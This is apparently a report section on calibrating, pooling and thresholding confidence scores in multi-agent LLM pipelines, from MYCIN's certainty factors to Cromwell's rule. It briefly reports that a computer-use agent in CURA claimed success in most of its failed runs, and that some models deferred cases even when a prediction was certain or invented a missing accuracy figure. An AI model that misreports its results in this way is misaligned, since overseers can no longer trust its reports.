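Agreement between judges whose errors are correlated is weaker evidence, but it is still evidence. Kohli's nine judges were right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous, and the majority was right 63.1% of the time when at least one judge dissented. Unanimity therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, rather than 9.1%.

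Agreement among one model's samples is often weaker evidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, collected by 53 people on a graduate course. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and from the AIME mathematics competition. Ding also ran a smaller test on Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 science questions. The likelihood ratios in the next table are calculated from the two accuracies.

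| Agreement | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy when they agree | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine judges, unanimous | 72% | 91% | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, at least 80% of samples | 63% | 80% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning, at least 80% | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, at least 80% | 58% | 64% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1, at least 80% | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |

GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 77% of the science questions, so agreement was of little use for deciding which answers to trust. It was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but not more accurate. Some of the consistency came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content on only 35% of questions.

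A fixed agreement bonus can't suit all of these cases. Adding 0.10 to a confidence of 0.8 implies a likelihood ratio of 2.25, which is about right for Sonnet's samples and far too much for GPT-4.1's. A bonus for agreement also needs a matching penalty for disagreement, because a program that only adds bonuses inflates its average confidence. Unanimity raised the probability that Kohli's panel was right from 72% to 91%, so a dissent had to lower it, in this case to 63%.

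### What changes after agents talk

Discussion lets agents correct each other, but it also makes their votes less independent. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) paired four small open models with five prompting styles to make up to 20 agents. The agents answered questions independently or in one of four arrangements. In a debate, every agent saw all the others' answers and could revise its own. In a chain, each agent saw the earlier agents' answers. Of the other two, one passed answers to a central agent and the other passed them up a tree.

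The same vote share corresponded to different levels of accuracy in different arrangements of agents. When agents answered school mathematics problems independently, the majority was right more often than its vote share suggested, because the agents that were wrong gave many different answers. Vote share was higher than the majority's accuracy when a chain of agents answered questions about common misconceptions.

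Having agents work in a chain raised the correlation between two agents' results by 18 percentage points compared with having them answer independently, and having them debate raised it by 12. Sharing an underlying model added 10 points and sharing a prompting style added only 1, so giving copies of one model different roles does little to diversify their errors. The 10-point figure is less certain, because the same analysis attributes almost none of the overall variation to sharing a model.

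Average accuracy can hide how many agents switch from right answers to wrong ones. On the misconception questions, debate led 26% of correct agents to wrong answers and 11% of wrong agents to right ones. Accuracy still rose by three points because most agents had started out wrong. On the mathematics problems, debate corrected 55% of wrong agents and misled only 6% of correct ones.

Huang and colleagues then trained a program to estimate the probability that a panel's answer is right. It represents the agents as a graph, a network whose links show who saw whose answers and which agents tend to be right or wrong on the same questions. It compares this graph with a second one, the "counterfactual" of the title, from a run where the same agents answered the same question without communicating.

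Averaged over five tests, the raw vote share had an ECE of 0.180 and an AUROC of 0.728 when used as a confidence. The trained program had an ECE of 0.056 and an AUROC of 0.836. Simply rescaling the vote share reduced the ECE to 0.070, so the program's main benefit was separating right answers from wrong ones. Little of that benefit came from the counterfactual. A version given only the graph after communication had an AUROC of 0.813, and adding the counterfactual comparison raised it to 0.819. A developer could therefore get most of the gain without running every agent twice, but would still need labelled questions to train the program.

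Long debates can leave agents with almost no independence. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when agents spent the same number of rounds reconsidering alone. Debate improved accuracy over the first vote by about one percentage point for two models, and the result for the third was inconclusive.

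Debate also makes stated confidence less reliable. One model in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reported an average confidence of 98.1% after debating hard arithmetic problems but was right 14.4% of the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), panels built from a single Claude model had confidence AUROCs of 0.44 and 0.48 after deliberating, no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The confidence of panels that combined different models still separated them to some extent.

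Theoretical work helps to explain the mixed results. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a model in which identical agents see all of each other's answers and update according to how many agents support each answer. On average, such discussion doesn't move them towards the truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that it does if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more often right. The second condition is hard to meet. *The Cost of Consensus* measured correlations of only 0.02 to 0.17 between confidence and correctness before its agents communicated.

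### When agreement helps

Voting usually does better than a typical single run, though it can do worse than the best model available. In *Weak-Link Optimization for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Collaboration*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added majority voting to four agent systems running on GPT-4o, and average scores rose by 1.4 to 3.8 points. This fits the Colombian result, where the vote did worse than the best of 15 models. Developers can use a vote to protect against a bad choice when they don't know which model is best for a task, but may gain nothing from adding weaker models if they do.

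Agreement is also stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two agents are each independently right 60% of the time. If wrong answers spread evenly over three options, an answer they agree on is right with probability 0.87. If the agents pick the same option 60% of the time when both are wrong, as in Kim and colleagues' data, the probability falls to 0.79. If wrong answers spread evenly over 999 numbers, the probability is above 0.999. In all six comparisons in Ding's data, agreement tracked correctness better on the AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, than on the four-option questions.

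The mathematics results suggest that discussion helps most when agents can recognise a correct argument. Elahi and colleagues found that debate improved scores on college exam questions by 4.4 points but lowered them by 3 to 8 points on four other tasks, including judging a text's stance and detecting hate speech. A pipeline that uses debate can record each agent's first answer. Agreement among those first answers is better evidence than agreement after debate, because no agent has yet copied another.

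Even weak agreement can save money by indicating when to stop sampling. Ding simulated a program that stopped once a consensus emerged, and it needed 60% fewer samples on average for the same error rate. The program used agreement to decide when more samples were unlikely to change the answer, which can work even if the answer is wrong.

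## Passing confidence along a chain and acting on a threshold

Pooling merges several scores for the same claim. Combining the scores of steps that build on one another is a different problem. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and an agent gives each a confidence of 0.95. Multiplying these scores gives 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Taking the lowest, as MYCIN did with the conditions of a rule, gives 0.95.

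In this example, each of the ten steps fails in five out of 100 runs, and the task succeeds only if every step does. If no two steps fail in the same run, 50 runs contain a failure and the task succeeds half the time. If all ten steps fail in the same five runs, it succeeds 95% of the time. The ten confidences alone therefore show only that the probability of success is between 0.5 and 0.95. Multiplying them gives the right answer if the failures are independent. Taking the minimum gives the highest possible value, which is right only if the steps all fail in the same runs.

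Failures often share a cause. Suppose an agent misreads the request in 4% of ten-step tasks, which makes every step fail, and otherwise each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. Each step still succeeds in about 95% of all runs, but the whole task succeeds in 0.96 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 87%. Lin and colleagues' exact rule multiplies the probabilities that each step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. The first probability here is 0.95. A successful first step shows that the agent read the request correctly, so the other nine are 0.99 each, and the product is again 0.87.

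When failures occur together, the probability that every step succeeds is higher than the product of the step confidences. Shared causes therefore can't explain a product that is far too high, and the step confidences are probably inflated. In Dai and Wang's tests, GPT-5.2's answers with a stated confidence of 95% were right 85% of the time. Ten independent steps with 85% accuracy would all succeed about 20% of the time, while the stated confidence implies 60%. These figures assume that one failed step ruins the task, so an agent that can retry may do better.

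### Conclusions that can be true anyway

A chain of inferences differs from a chain of tasks, because a conclusion can be true even if a claim it rests on is false. If claim *B* supports conclusion *C*, the probability of *C* is:

*P*(*C*) = *P*(*C* if *B* is true) × *P*(*B*) + *P*(*C* if *B* is false) × [1 − *P*(*B*)]

Multiplying two confidences leaves out the chance that the conclusion is true even if the earlier claim is false. In the invoice example, let *B* be the claim that a ledger entry refers to this invoice. If *B* is true, the probability that the company has paid the invoice is 0.95. If *B* is false, the probability is 0.20, as for any other invoice. When *B* has a probability of 0.40, the correct result is (0.40 × 0.95) + (0.60 × 0.20) = 0.50, but multiplication gives only 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38. When *B* is certainly false, the correct result is 0.20, but multiplication gives 0.

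The gap grows with the length of the chain. In the next table, the first claim has a probability of 0.9. Each later claim has a probability of 0.9 if the previous claim is true and 0.2 if the previous claim is false.

| Claims in the chain | Correct probability of the last claim | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

The correct probability settles at about 0.67, while the product keeps falling towards 0. MYCIN also multiplied along its chains, but its factors represented changes in belief, so a result of 0 left the prior unchanged. In a program that multiplies probabilities, a result of 0 means the conclusion is certainly false.

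The formula assumes that the earlier evidence bears on *C* only through *B*. Mr. Holmes's earthquake violates that assumption because it makes the alarm more likely and a burglary less likely.

### Agents that hand over a probability

In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained agents to pass on a probability with each answer. After answering, an agent writes a short analysis of what could be wrong and then chooses between two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. The program calculates the confidence from the relative probabilities of the two tokens, so the agent never writes a number.

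The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and, separately, analyses that led to a confidence close to the outcome. They used another training signal to adjust the confidence directly. They trained the first agent, froze it, and then trained the second on the first agent's actual reports. They gave extra weight to the parts of the second agent's output that changed when they hid the first agent's confidence.

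All the agents started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In the handoff arrangement, one agent researched part of a question and another finished it. In fusion, the second agent received two reports on the same part. For logic and mathematics, the second agent reviewed a complete answer. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| System | Handoff | Fusion | Logic review | Maths review |
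|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained agent | 50.5 | 50.5 | 71.5 | 72.8 |
| Trained agents, no confidence passed | 47.5 | 54.8 | 73.9 | 72.9 |
| Trained agents, confidence passed | 59.0 | 61.5 | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| Same agents, confidence hidden | 50.0 | 55.0 | 76.3 | 77.4 |
| Same agents, random confidence | 49.3 | 54.8 | 73.9 | 73.1 |

In the handoff arrangement, hiding the first agent's confidence from the second removed most of the gain. The second agent also searched more when that confidence was low, which suggests that it used the number sensibly. In mathematics, most of the gain remained without the number, so that part must have come from the training itself. Random numbers did more harm there than removing the number.

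Fan and colleagues also conclude that an uncalibrated confidence can be worse than none, because fusion accuracy fell to 51.8% when they removed the direct adjustment. However, they describe removing it only from the second agent's training, so the confidence this agent received may still have been well calibrated. The random numbers are better evidence for the conclusion. When the agents wrote their confidence as text, handoff accuracy was only 50.0%, and the first agent's confidence on logic questions separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

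The agents also worked in longer chains than they had trained on. On questions that took four steps, they were right 20.2% of the time, compared with 17.2% for agents that passed no confidence. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.174 instead of 0.674, but always stating 20.2% confidence would have scored 0.161. The agents' confidence ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.756, but its overall level was off.

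### The threshold that follows from costs

A program that has a good probability still needs a threshold. Suppose it can either act on a claim or leave things as they are. Acting on a false claim is a false alarm, with cost *F*, and failing to act on a true one is a miss, with cost *M*. If the claim has probability *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F* and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is therefore better when:

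*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

In the invoice example, suppose rejecting an invoice the company still owes costs $900 in disputes and late fees. Paying an invoice twice costs $100 on average, because most suppliers return the money. The threshold is 900 ÷ (900 + 100), or 0.90. If the probability that the invoice has already been paid is 0.95, sending the rejection letter has an expected cost of $45 and not sending it has an expected cost of $95, so the program should send it.

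Now suppose the score is 0.95 but only 80% of invoices with that score have been paid. Sending the letter then has an expected cost of $180, compared with $80 for not sending it. The program still sends the letter, which costs $100 more per invoice on average.

Under this formula, a threshold of 0.90 is right only if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. When an agent quarantines suspicious emails, a miss may be worse, since a delayed email is usually a nuisance and a stolen password can be a disaster. A developer who picks 0.90 because it sounds cautious may therefore be choosing the riskier setting. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.10.

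A third option, asking a person, creates a second threshold. If a review costs $30 and the reviewer is always right, the invoice program should act above 0.97, do nothing below 0.30 and ask in between. The upper threshold, 1 − 30/900, follows the rule of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju from the start of the report. An invoice with a score of 0.95 should therefore go to a person even if the score is accurate. Review costs are fairly easy to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which covers content moderation, multiplies the reviewers' time by their hourly pay.

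Models don't reliably apply such a rule themselves. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models make predictions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and then choose whether to act on the prediction or hand the case to a person. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple predictor for similar cases. GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once that accuracy passed 53%. For two other models, the fitted threshold was above 100%, which implies that they would have handed over most cases even when the prediction was certain. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones from the same family.

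Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as a handover raised its share of correct choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Also letting it reason at length raised the share to 78.8%. Training it on worked calculations made its choices almost perfect, but only when the prompt supplied the accuracy. Without that figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. Ordinary code can do the calculation without any training, so the hard part is getting a reliable probability to put into it.

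### MYCIN's cutoff of 0.2

MYCIN's best-known threshold was meant to save work, not to account for such costs. Many of MYCIN's rules treated a condition as known only if its certainty factor was above 0.2. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that without this cutoff, the program would have pursued very weak evidence and asked doctors questions whose answers could hardly affect the result. Jerry Wallis later used the cutoff to stop searches along chains of rules. If three links have factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, their product is 0.196, which is below the cutoff, so there is no point in asking about the evidence at the start of the chain.

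The cutoff also affected how people chose factors. In 1976, Victor Yu's scale for his meningitis rules rose in steps of 0.05, and his weakest rules, at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, were below the cutoff. No single weak rule could make MYCIN treat a condition as known, but five rules at 0.05, three at 0.10 or two at 0.15 could do so together. In an e-mail summarising a meeting about this, Carli Scott, another member of the team, wrote that Yu had adjusted various factors to make the scale work with the cutoff and the combining formula before settling on it.

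Bill Clancey replied that the exact factors hardly mattered above 0.2 but mattered a great deal below it. Under MYCIN's formula, for example, two rules at 0.10 combine to 0.19 and miss the 0.2 threshold, while two at 0.11 combine to 0.21 and pass. Clancey argued that changing a factor to improve the program's performance defeated the purpose of writing each rule as an independent piece of knowledge. He also couldn't see how findings that each counted as "not known" could add up to knowledge: "Above that point I know something; below it I know nothing."

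This last objection is weak, because several small pieces of evidence can justify a decision that none of them justifies alone. Yu answered that he had used 0.2 only because the rest of the program did, and that he could easily adjust his factors to a different cutoff. But if the factors had to be changed whenever the cutoff changed, they measured something other than the strength of the evidence. Bruce Buchanan similarly didn't want Yu's rules to depend on a combining formula that the team hoped to replace.

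Within a week, Clancey partly conceded. He wrote that he had no problem with the cutoff itself and that the real question was whether the rules were independent. He thought a rule with a small factor might even be more likely to be independent, because an expert would have given it a larger factor if it had been useful in combination with others.

The team also admitted that its certainty factors mixed a disease's probability with its importance, as in the extra weight for *Pseudomonas*. A lower threshold for deadly infections would have been cleaner, but MYCIN's cutoff was fixed at 0.2, so rule writers had little choice but to raise the factors. The team considered letting individual rules control the cutoff but never built this feature. Even this change would not have been enough, because the decision to treat depends on how probable the infection is, and a certainty factor measures a change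 in belief.

Developers of agent pipelines can easily repeat Yu's early adjustments. Suppose a phishing email scores 0.88, just under a threshold of 0.90, so the developer raises the boost for new domains from 0.20 to 0.23. The program now catches that email, but the change also raises the score of every legitimate email from a new domain. If the program misses too many phishing emails in general, the developer should lower the threshold. If it gives new domains too little weight, past emails with known outcomes should show it. After a single bad result, it is better to do as Yu later did, leaving the numbers alone and looking for missing information.

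### Using confidence to trigger debate or review

A pipeline can also use a threshold to choose which cases get more work. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether one statement in a student essay supports another, attacks it or has no relation to it. When Flash's confidence was below the threshold, two agents argued for the two most likely labels and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose between them. The last column gives the F1 score averaged over the three labels. Missed and wrongly assigned labels both lower F1, so higher is better.

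| Confidence needed to skip the debate | Share of 2,407 pairs debated | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (no debates) | 0% | 0.562 |
| Above 0.60 | 12% | 0.583 |
| Above 0.70 | 14% | 0.585 |
| Above 0.75 | 48% | 0.571 |
| Above 0.80 | 49% | 0.570 |
| Every pair debated | 100% | 0.561 |

With the threshold at 0.70, debate corrected 84 labels and spoiled 48. Debating every pair corrected 249 and spoiled 236, a net gain of only 13. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 added 828 debates, presumably because the model often reported a confidence of 0.75 or very close to it. When a model favours a few confidence values, a small change in the threshold can more than triple the number of debates.

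The gate's benefit is less certain than it looks in the table. Baba and Chudziak picked the 0.70 threshold after seeing these test results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro working alone scored 0.578. They didn't test whether the difference was statistically significant.

Low confidence may indicate that an answer is probably wrong, but not that a debate would fix it. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, found that debating every question in a set of school mathematics problems corrected 19.1% of answers and spoiled 14.0%, raising accuracy from 71.3% to 76.4%. Starting a debate only when confidence was below 0.8 gave 72.6%. Their own method reached 84.8% with a small classifier that used the model's confidence and signs of hesitation in its answer and self-critique. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the confidence threshold, which its inventors tune for each task. But the classifier also did better on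 medical exam questions, with 82.0% accuracy against 79.2% for the threshold, and there it matched the accuracy of debating every question while using about a third of the tokens.

The agents that passed probabilities to each other also gained little from a second attempt. Sending the least confident 20% of handoff answers back for another search raised overall accuracy by 0.74 points, while rechecking a random 20% lowered it by 0.17 points. Selecting answers by confidence therefore worked better than selecting them at random, but the second search seldom helped.

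The same reasoning applies to human review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that cases should be ranked for review by how likely the answer is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong answer would do, what a review costs and whether a reviewer could fix the error. When people could review 20% of cases, this ranking nearly tied with ranking by risk alone on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. It did better on another measure, but that result depended on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors people can fix.

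The error rate above a fixed threshold also varies by task. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a model that judges other models' answers and passes uncertain cases to a stronger judge. Of the model's judgments with a confidence of at least 0.9, 2.1% were wrong on one benchmark, 6.5% on a second and 6.9% on a third, although faulty reference labels inflated the last figure. On the second benchmark, only 138 judgments reached 0.9, so the threshold saved little work.

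Some designs therefore derive the threshold from an acceptable error rate. *LoMASA* (2026), an assistant that prepares sales quotes, does this and sends the hardest cases to a person. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) add a safety margin in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*. Their program looks up past cases that resemble the current debate and calculates a cautious lower estimate of how often the answer was right. It acts only if that estimate passes the threshold and otherwise asks a person.

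Reviewers also need to know when a confidence score is useful. *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*, a developer guide from Amazon Web Services, recommends showing the agent's confidence when a person is checking whether a recommendation is correct. It says the score is less useful when a person must approve a risky action, because the agent would not have proposed an action it judged to be wrong. For those approvals, it recommends independent signals, such as policy checks and warnings about unusual behaviour. The guide gives no measurements, but a computer-use agent in *CURA* claimed success in 90% of its failed runs, which is a good reason to follow this advice.

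## Caps, floors and Cromwell's rule

A pipeline may restrict a score to a fixed range before comparing it with a threshold. Triage Warden's worked example caps the score at 0.99, however many boosts are added, and Tessl's scores run only from 0.3 to 0.9. An obvious defence of such limits is that a program should never be certain. Statisticians have a good argument for this principle, which they call Cromwell's rule, but the argument doesn't justify a cap nearly as strict as 0.99.

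### Why a probability of 0 never changes

The statistician Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, Lindley (1980) suggested adding it to the axioms of probability. Under this rule, if a quantity can take only a finite number of values, none of them should have a probability of zero. In *The Philosophy of Statistics*, Lindley (2000) states the rule as a condition on certainty, where *A* has a probability of 1 given *B* only if *A* is a logical consequence of *B*.

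Cromwell's rule gets its name from a letter that Oliver Cromwell wrote to the Church of Scotland in 1650. According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, he wanted the church to stop supporting the return of Charles II and asked its leaders to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

The argument for Cromwell's rule comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio. A prior of 0 means odds of 0, which stay at 0 when multiplied by any finite number. A claim with a prior of 1 is also stuck, because its negation has a prior of 0. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the same point with log odds, where 0 and 1 are infinitely far from every other probability, so no finite amount of evidence can move a probability to or from either one.

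In Lindley's example, a scientist is certain that a sequence of zeros and ones behaves like tosses of a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, the scientist still gives the next digit an even chance of being 1, which breaks none of the usual rules of probability. Suppose instead that the scientist had allowed one chance in a million that every digit is 0. Lindley elsewhere suggested the same allowance for the moon being made of green cheese. Each zero doubles the odds that every digit is 0, so 20 zeros multiply them by slightly more than a million and make the hypothesis about as likely as not. After 30 zeros, its probability is 0.999.

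Certainty also makes some disagreements impossible to settle. If one scientist is sure that a claim is false and another thinks it possible, no experiment can make them agree. A pipeline that multiplies the odds from several agents has a similar problem. An agent that states 100% contributes infinite odds, which outweigh anything the others found. If another agent states 0%, the product is infinity times zero, which is undefined.

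### The exception for logic

Lindley doesn't apply Cromwell's rule to statements that logic can prove true or false. For example, most people would give a probability of 0.1 to the millionth digit of pi being 7, but an accurate calculation can move that probability to 0 or 1.

According to Arbital, some people would extend Cromwell's rule to logical facts. They have a point, since people make mistakes in proofs and calculations. The objection is that probability theory requires probabilities of 0 and 1. For example, the probability that a coin lands either heads or not heads must be exactly 1, and the probability that it does both must be 0.

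Much of this dispute disappears once we distinguish a logical truth from the belief that someone has worked it out correctly. Under the formulas, "heads or not heads" can have a probability of 1, while a careful person gives 0.999 to "my calculation contains no slip". A pipeline nearly always deals with the second kind of claim. Logic determines whether a large number is prime, but we learn from experience how often a model is right about such numbers, so Cromwell's rule applies to our confidence in its answers.

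### Zeros and ones in expert systems

Under MYCIN's revised formula, opposing evidence could not lower a certainty factor of 1. Combining 1 with −0.99 still gives 1, whereas the subtraction that van Melle replaced would have given 0.01. Combining 1 with −1 is undefined.

If a factor stands for a likelihood ratio, the new behaviour is correct, because a factor of 1 then means an infinite ratio. That leaves open whether any rule should have an infinite ratio. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes MYCIN's certain rules as often definitional, which would bring them under the exception for logic. But a definitional rule still depends on its inputs, so if a doctor enters a mistaken laboratory result as certain, the conclusion is certain too.

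Zero probabilities caused more visible trouble in Pathfinder. Its expert could say that a finding never occurs in a disease. If that finding was then recorded, simple Bayes multiplied the disease's probability by 0, and no later finding could raise it. If the recorded findings ruled out every disease, all the probabilities were 0 and the program could not rescale them to sum to 1.

This happened in two of the 26 cases, and Heckerman dropped both from his comparison of formulas. Their lists of findings had confused the expert, but confusing lists also occur in practice, so the high rating for simple Bayes omits its two worst failures. Naive Dempster-Shafer could not fail this way because it ignored evidence against a disease. *Studies of Pathfinder Diagnostic Performance* attributes misdiagnoses in 10% of cases to incorrect zeros, but that figure may come from a different test.

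Some of the expert's zero probabilities were wrong. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) describes a feature made up of clusters of certain immune cells. Nathwani, the expert, had said that these clusters never occur in most of the diseases. While evaluating the program, he saw small numbers of them where he had not expected any. He paid close attention to the clusters in his daily work over the next year and then supplied better probabilities.

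A zero probability can cause errors even after someone corrects it. Pathfinder's second version gave zero probability to cat scratch disease without necrosis (dead tissue), so the expert didn't have to estimate how often another finding occurs in such cases. If he later changes the zero to a small positive number, the program needs that estimate, and he may forget to provide it. Heckerman and Nathwani made several errors of this kind while revising the program, and one of these errors hurt its performance in one of 53 test cases.

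### What the rule leaves open

Replacing every zero with a floor such as 0.01 would have been a poor remedy. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) reports that Pathfinder came to hold more than 14,000 probabilities, some of them around one in a million. Suppose a finding occurs in half the patients with one disease and in one in a million with another. Its likelihood ratio between the two is 500,000, but a floor of 0.01 would cut that to 50. A floor on the probabilities of the diseases themselves would be worse. With 51 diseases, each kept at 0.01 or above, no diagnosis could exceed 0.50 because the other 50 would always hold at least half the probability.

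Cromwell's rule excludes only 0 and 1, so it allows scores of both 0.95 and 0.999999. Which is better depends on how often such claims are true. We can compare them using log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened, so lower is better. A claim with a score of 0.99 has a log loss of 0.01 if it is true and 4.6 if it is false. A false claim with a score of 1 has an infinite log loss. The table gives the average log loss for claims that all receive the same score.

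| Score given to every claim | 80% are true | 99% are true | 99.9% are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.237 | 0.225 |
| 0.95 | 0.640 | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| 0.999 | 1.382 | 0.070 | 0.008 |
| 1.00 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The first column is close to a real case. In Dai and Wang's tests, the answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 100 were right 79% of the time. Capping such scores at 0.99 obeys Cromwell's rule and removes the infinite penalty, but it leaves most of the overconfidence in place. The average loss is still about 0.93, compared with 0.69 if every answer gets a score of 0.5 and 0.50 if every answer gets 0.8.

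Lowering a cap can increase the log loss. If 99.9% of the claims are true, capping their confidence at 0.95 makes the expected log loss about seven times as high as it would be at 0.999.

### Strong cases, weak cases and order

A cap also hides the difference between strong and weak cases, as with Triage Warden's emails, and averages don't fully capture this harm. Under a cap of 0.95, a claim with a 1 in 21 chance of being false gets the same score as one with a 1 in 10,000 chance. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* mentions that PROSPECTOR did not have MYCIN's problem of scores crowding towards 1, because likelihood ratios have no upper limit.

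A cap can also make a threshold unreachable. In the invoice program with a $30 review, the right policy was to act above 0.97. If the program caps its scores at 0.95, it sends every strong case to a person, even when the evidence would justify acting alone. The developer might then lower the threshold to 0.95 to clear the queue, and the program would act on all the capped cases, including those that would have scored below 0.97 without the cap.

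The timing of the cap also matters. Suppose a program starts at even odds and limits its score to the range 0.05 to 0.95 after every update. It then receives two pieces of evidence, one favouring the claim with a likelihood ratio of 100 and the other opposing it just as strongly. The two should cancel and leave the probability at 0.50.

| Order of the evidence | After the first piece | After applying the limit | After both pieces |
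|---|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Against, then for | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.84 |

The limit discards part of the first piece of evidence and none of the second, so the later piece determines the result. An agent that searches the ledger before reading the supplier's email could reach the opposite conclusion from one that reads the email first. The program can avoid this by keeping an uncapped running total in log odds and applying any limit only to the final probability. Limiting the running total makes some sense if the truth of the claim can change, such as whether a server is working, because old evidence then deserves less weight.

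### Limits with a reason behind them

Limits are useful for catching malformed values. *Defensive Multi‑Agent Scoring* (Romitelli, 2026) describes a program in which several agents review blog posts and each returns a score and a confidence. The program clamps both numbers to between 0 and 100 so that one absurd value can't dominate the average. An agent that fails completely gets 0 for both. The program leaves that pair out of the average but keeps it in the record to show that a review is missing. Counting a failed agent's 0 alongside scores of 80 and 90 would lower the average from 85 to 57.

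It would be safer to reject values outside the range and ask again. Clamping 150 to 100 turns a sign of malfunction into the highest possible score. Clamping also misses a model that writes 0.9 when it means 90. Limits can hide errors in the program's own arithmetic too. Romitelli found that his agents' weights added up to 1.1. If the program didn't rescale them, scores of 95 from every agent would produce 104.5, which a cap would reduce to a believable 100.

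A second good reason for a limit is that the whole calculation may rest on a mistake. Let *ε* be the probability of that. Lindley's formula then averages over the two possibilities:

final probability = (1 − *ε*) × (probability if the model is right) + *ε* × (probability if the model is wrong)

Suppose the invoice program searches the wrong supplier's ledger in 1% of cases. In those cases its score carries no information, and the chance that the company has paid the invoice is the usual 20%. A score of 0.999 becomes 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.991. A score of 1 becomes 0.992, and a score of 0 becomes 0.002. These limits follow from an error that somebody can look for and count. They aren't symmetrical, and unlike a hard cap they keep the scores in order. They also limit the loss from rare gross errors, since a wrong answer with a score of 0.992 adds a loss of 4.8 rather than an infinite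 one.

The allowance should change when the evidence looks strange. Lindley recommends working with a simple model that is very probably adequate, but being ready to abandon it if unexpected data make it less probable. When two findings contradict each other at 100 to 1, there is some reason to suspect that one of them is an error or belongs to another case. Pathfinder's two lists of all-zero probabilities were a similar warning, and it would have been better to ask the trainee to check the findings than to print a diagnosis.

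Somebody has to compare a program's scores with outcomes to get *ε*, because the program can't get it from its own confidence. Lindley cites a proof by the statistician Philip Dawid that people who follow Bayes' rule are certain, by their own probabilities, that they will be well calibrated. This holds even for the scientist who still believes the coin is fair after 100 zeros.

### Estimating a limit, even with no errors so far

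Suppose a developer checks 400 claims with scores above 0.99 and finds that 12 are wrong. The estimated error rate is 3%, so these claims should have a score of about 0.97.

If none of the 400 is wrong, the same calculation gives an error rate of 0, which implies the certainty that Cromwell's rule forbids. A standard shortcut, the rule of three, gives an upper limit instead. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent checks is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an *e* of roughly 3/*n*. After 300 checks with no errors, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%.

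That is an upper bound, not the best estimate for the next claim. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, recommend starting with a prior for the error rate, updating it with the results of the checks, and using the average of the updated distribution. If all error rates are equally likely beforehand, that average is 1/(*n* + 2). If experience with similar pipelines is worth about as much as 100 earlier checks with 2 errors, the average is 2/(*n* + 100). The table shows the highest score each estimate supports.

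| Checks, all correct | Rule of three | All error rates equally likely | Prior worth 2 errors in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.969 | 0.985 |
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| 3,000 | 0.999 | 0.9997 | 0.9994 |

The prior matters most when there are few checks. Winkler and colleagues found that priors meant to express ignorance give very different answers when no errors have occurred, so a developer can't avoid the choice by picking a "neutral" one. They prefer priors based on existing knowledge. In their example, 167 patients received a new X-ray contrast agent without a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the risk at up to 1.8%, although the old agent's risk was 0.15%. A prior based on the old agent gives an average risk of 0.022%.

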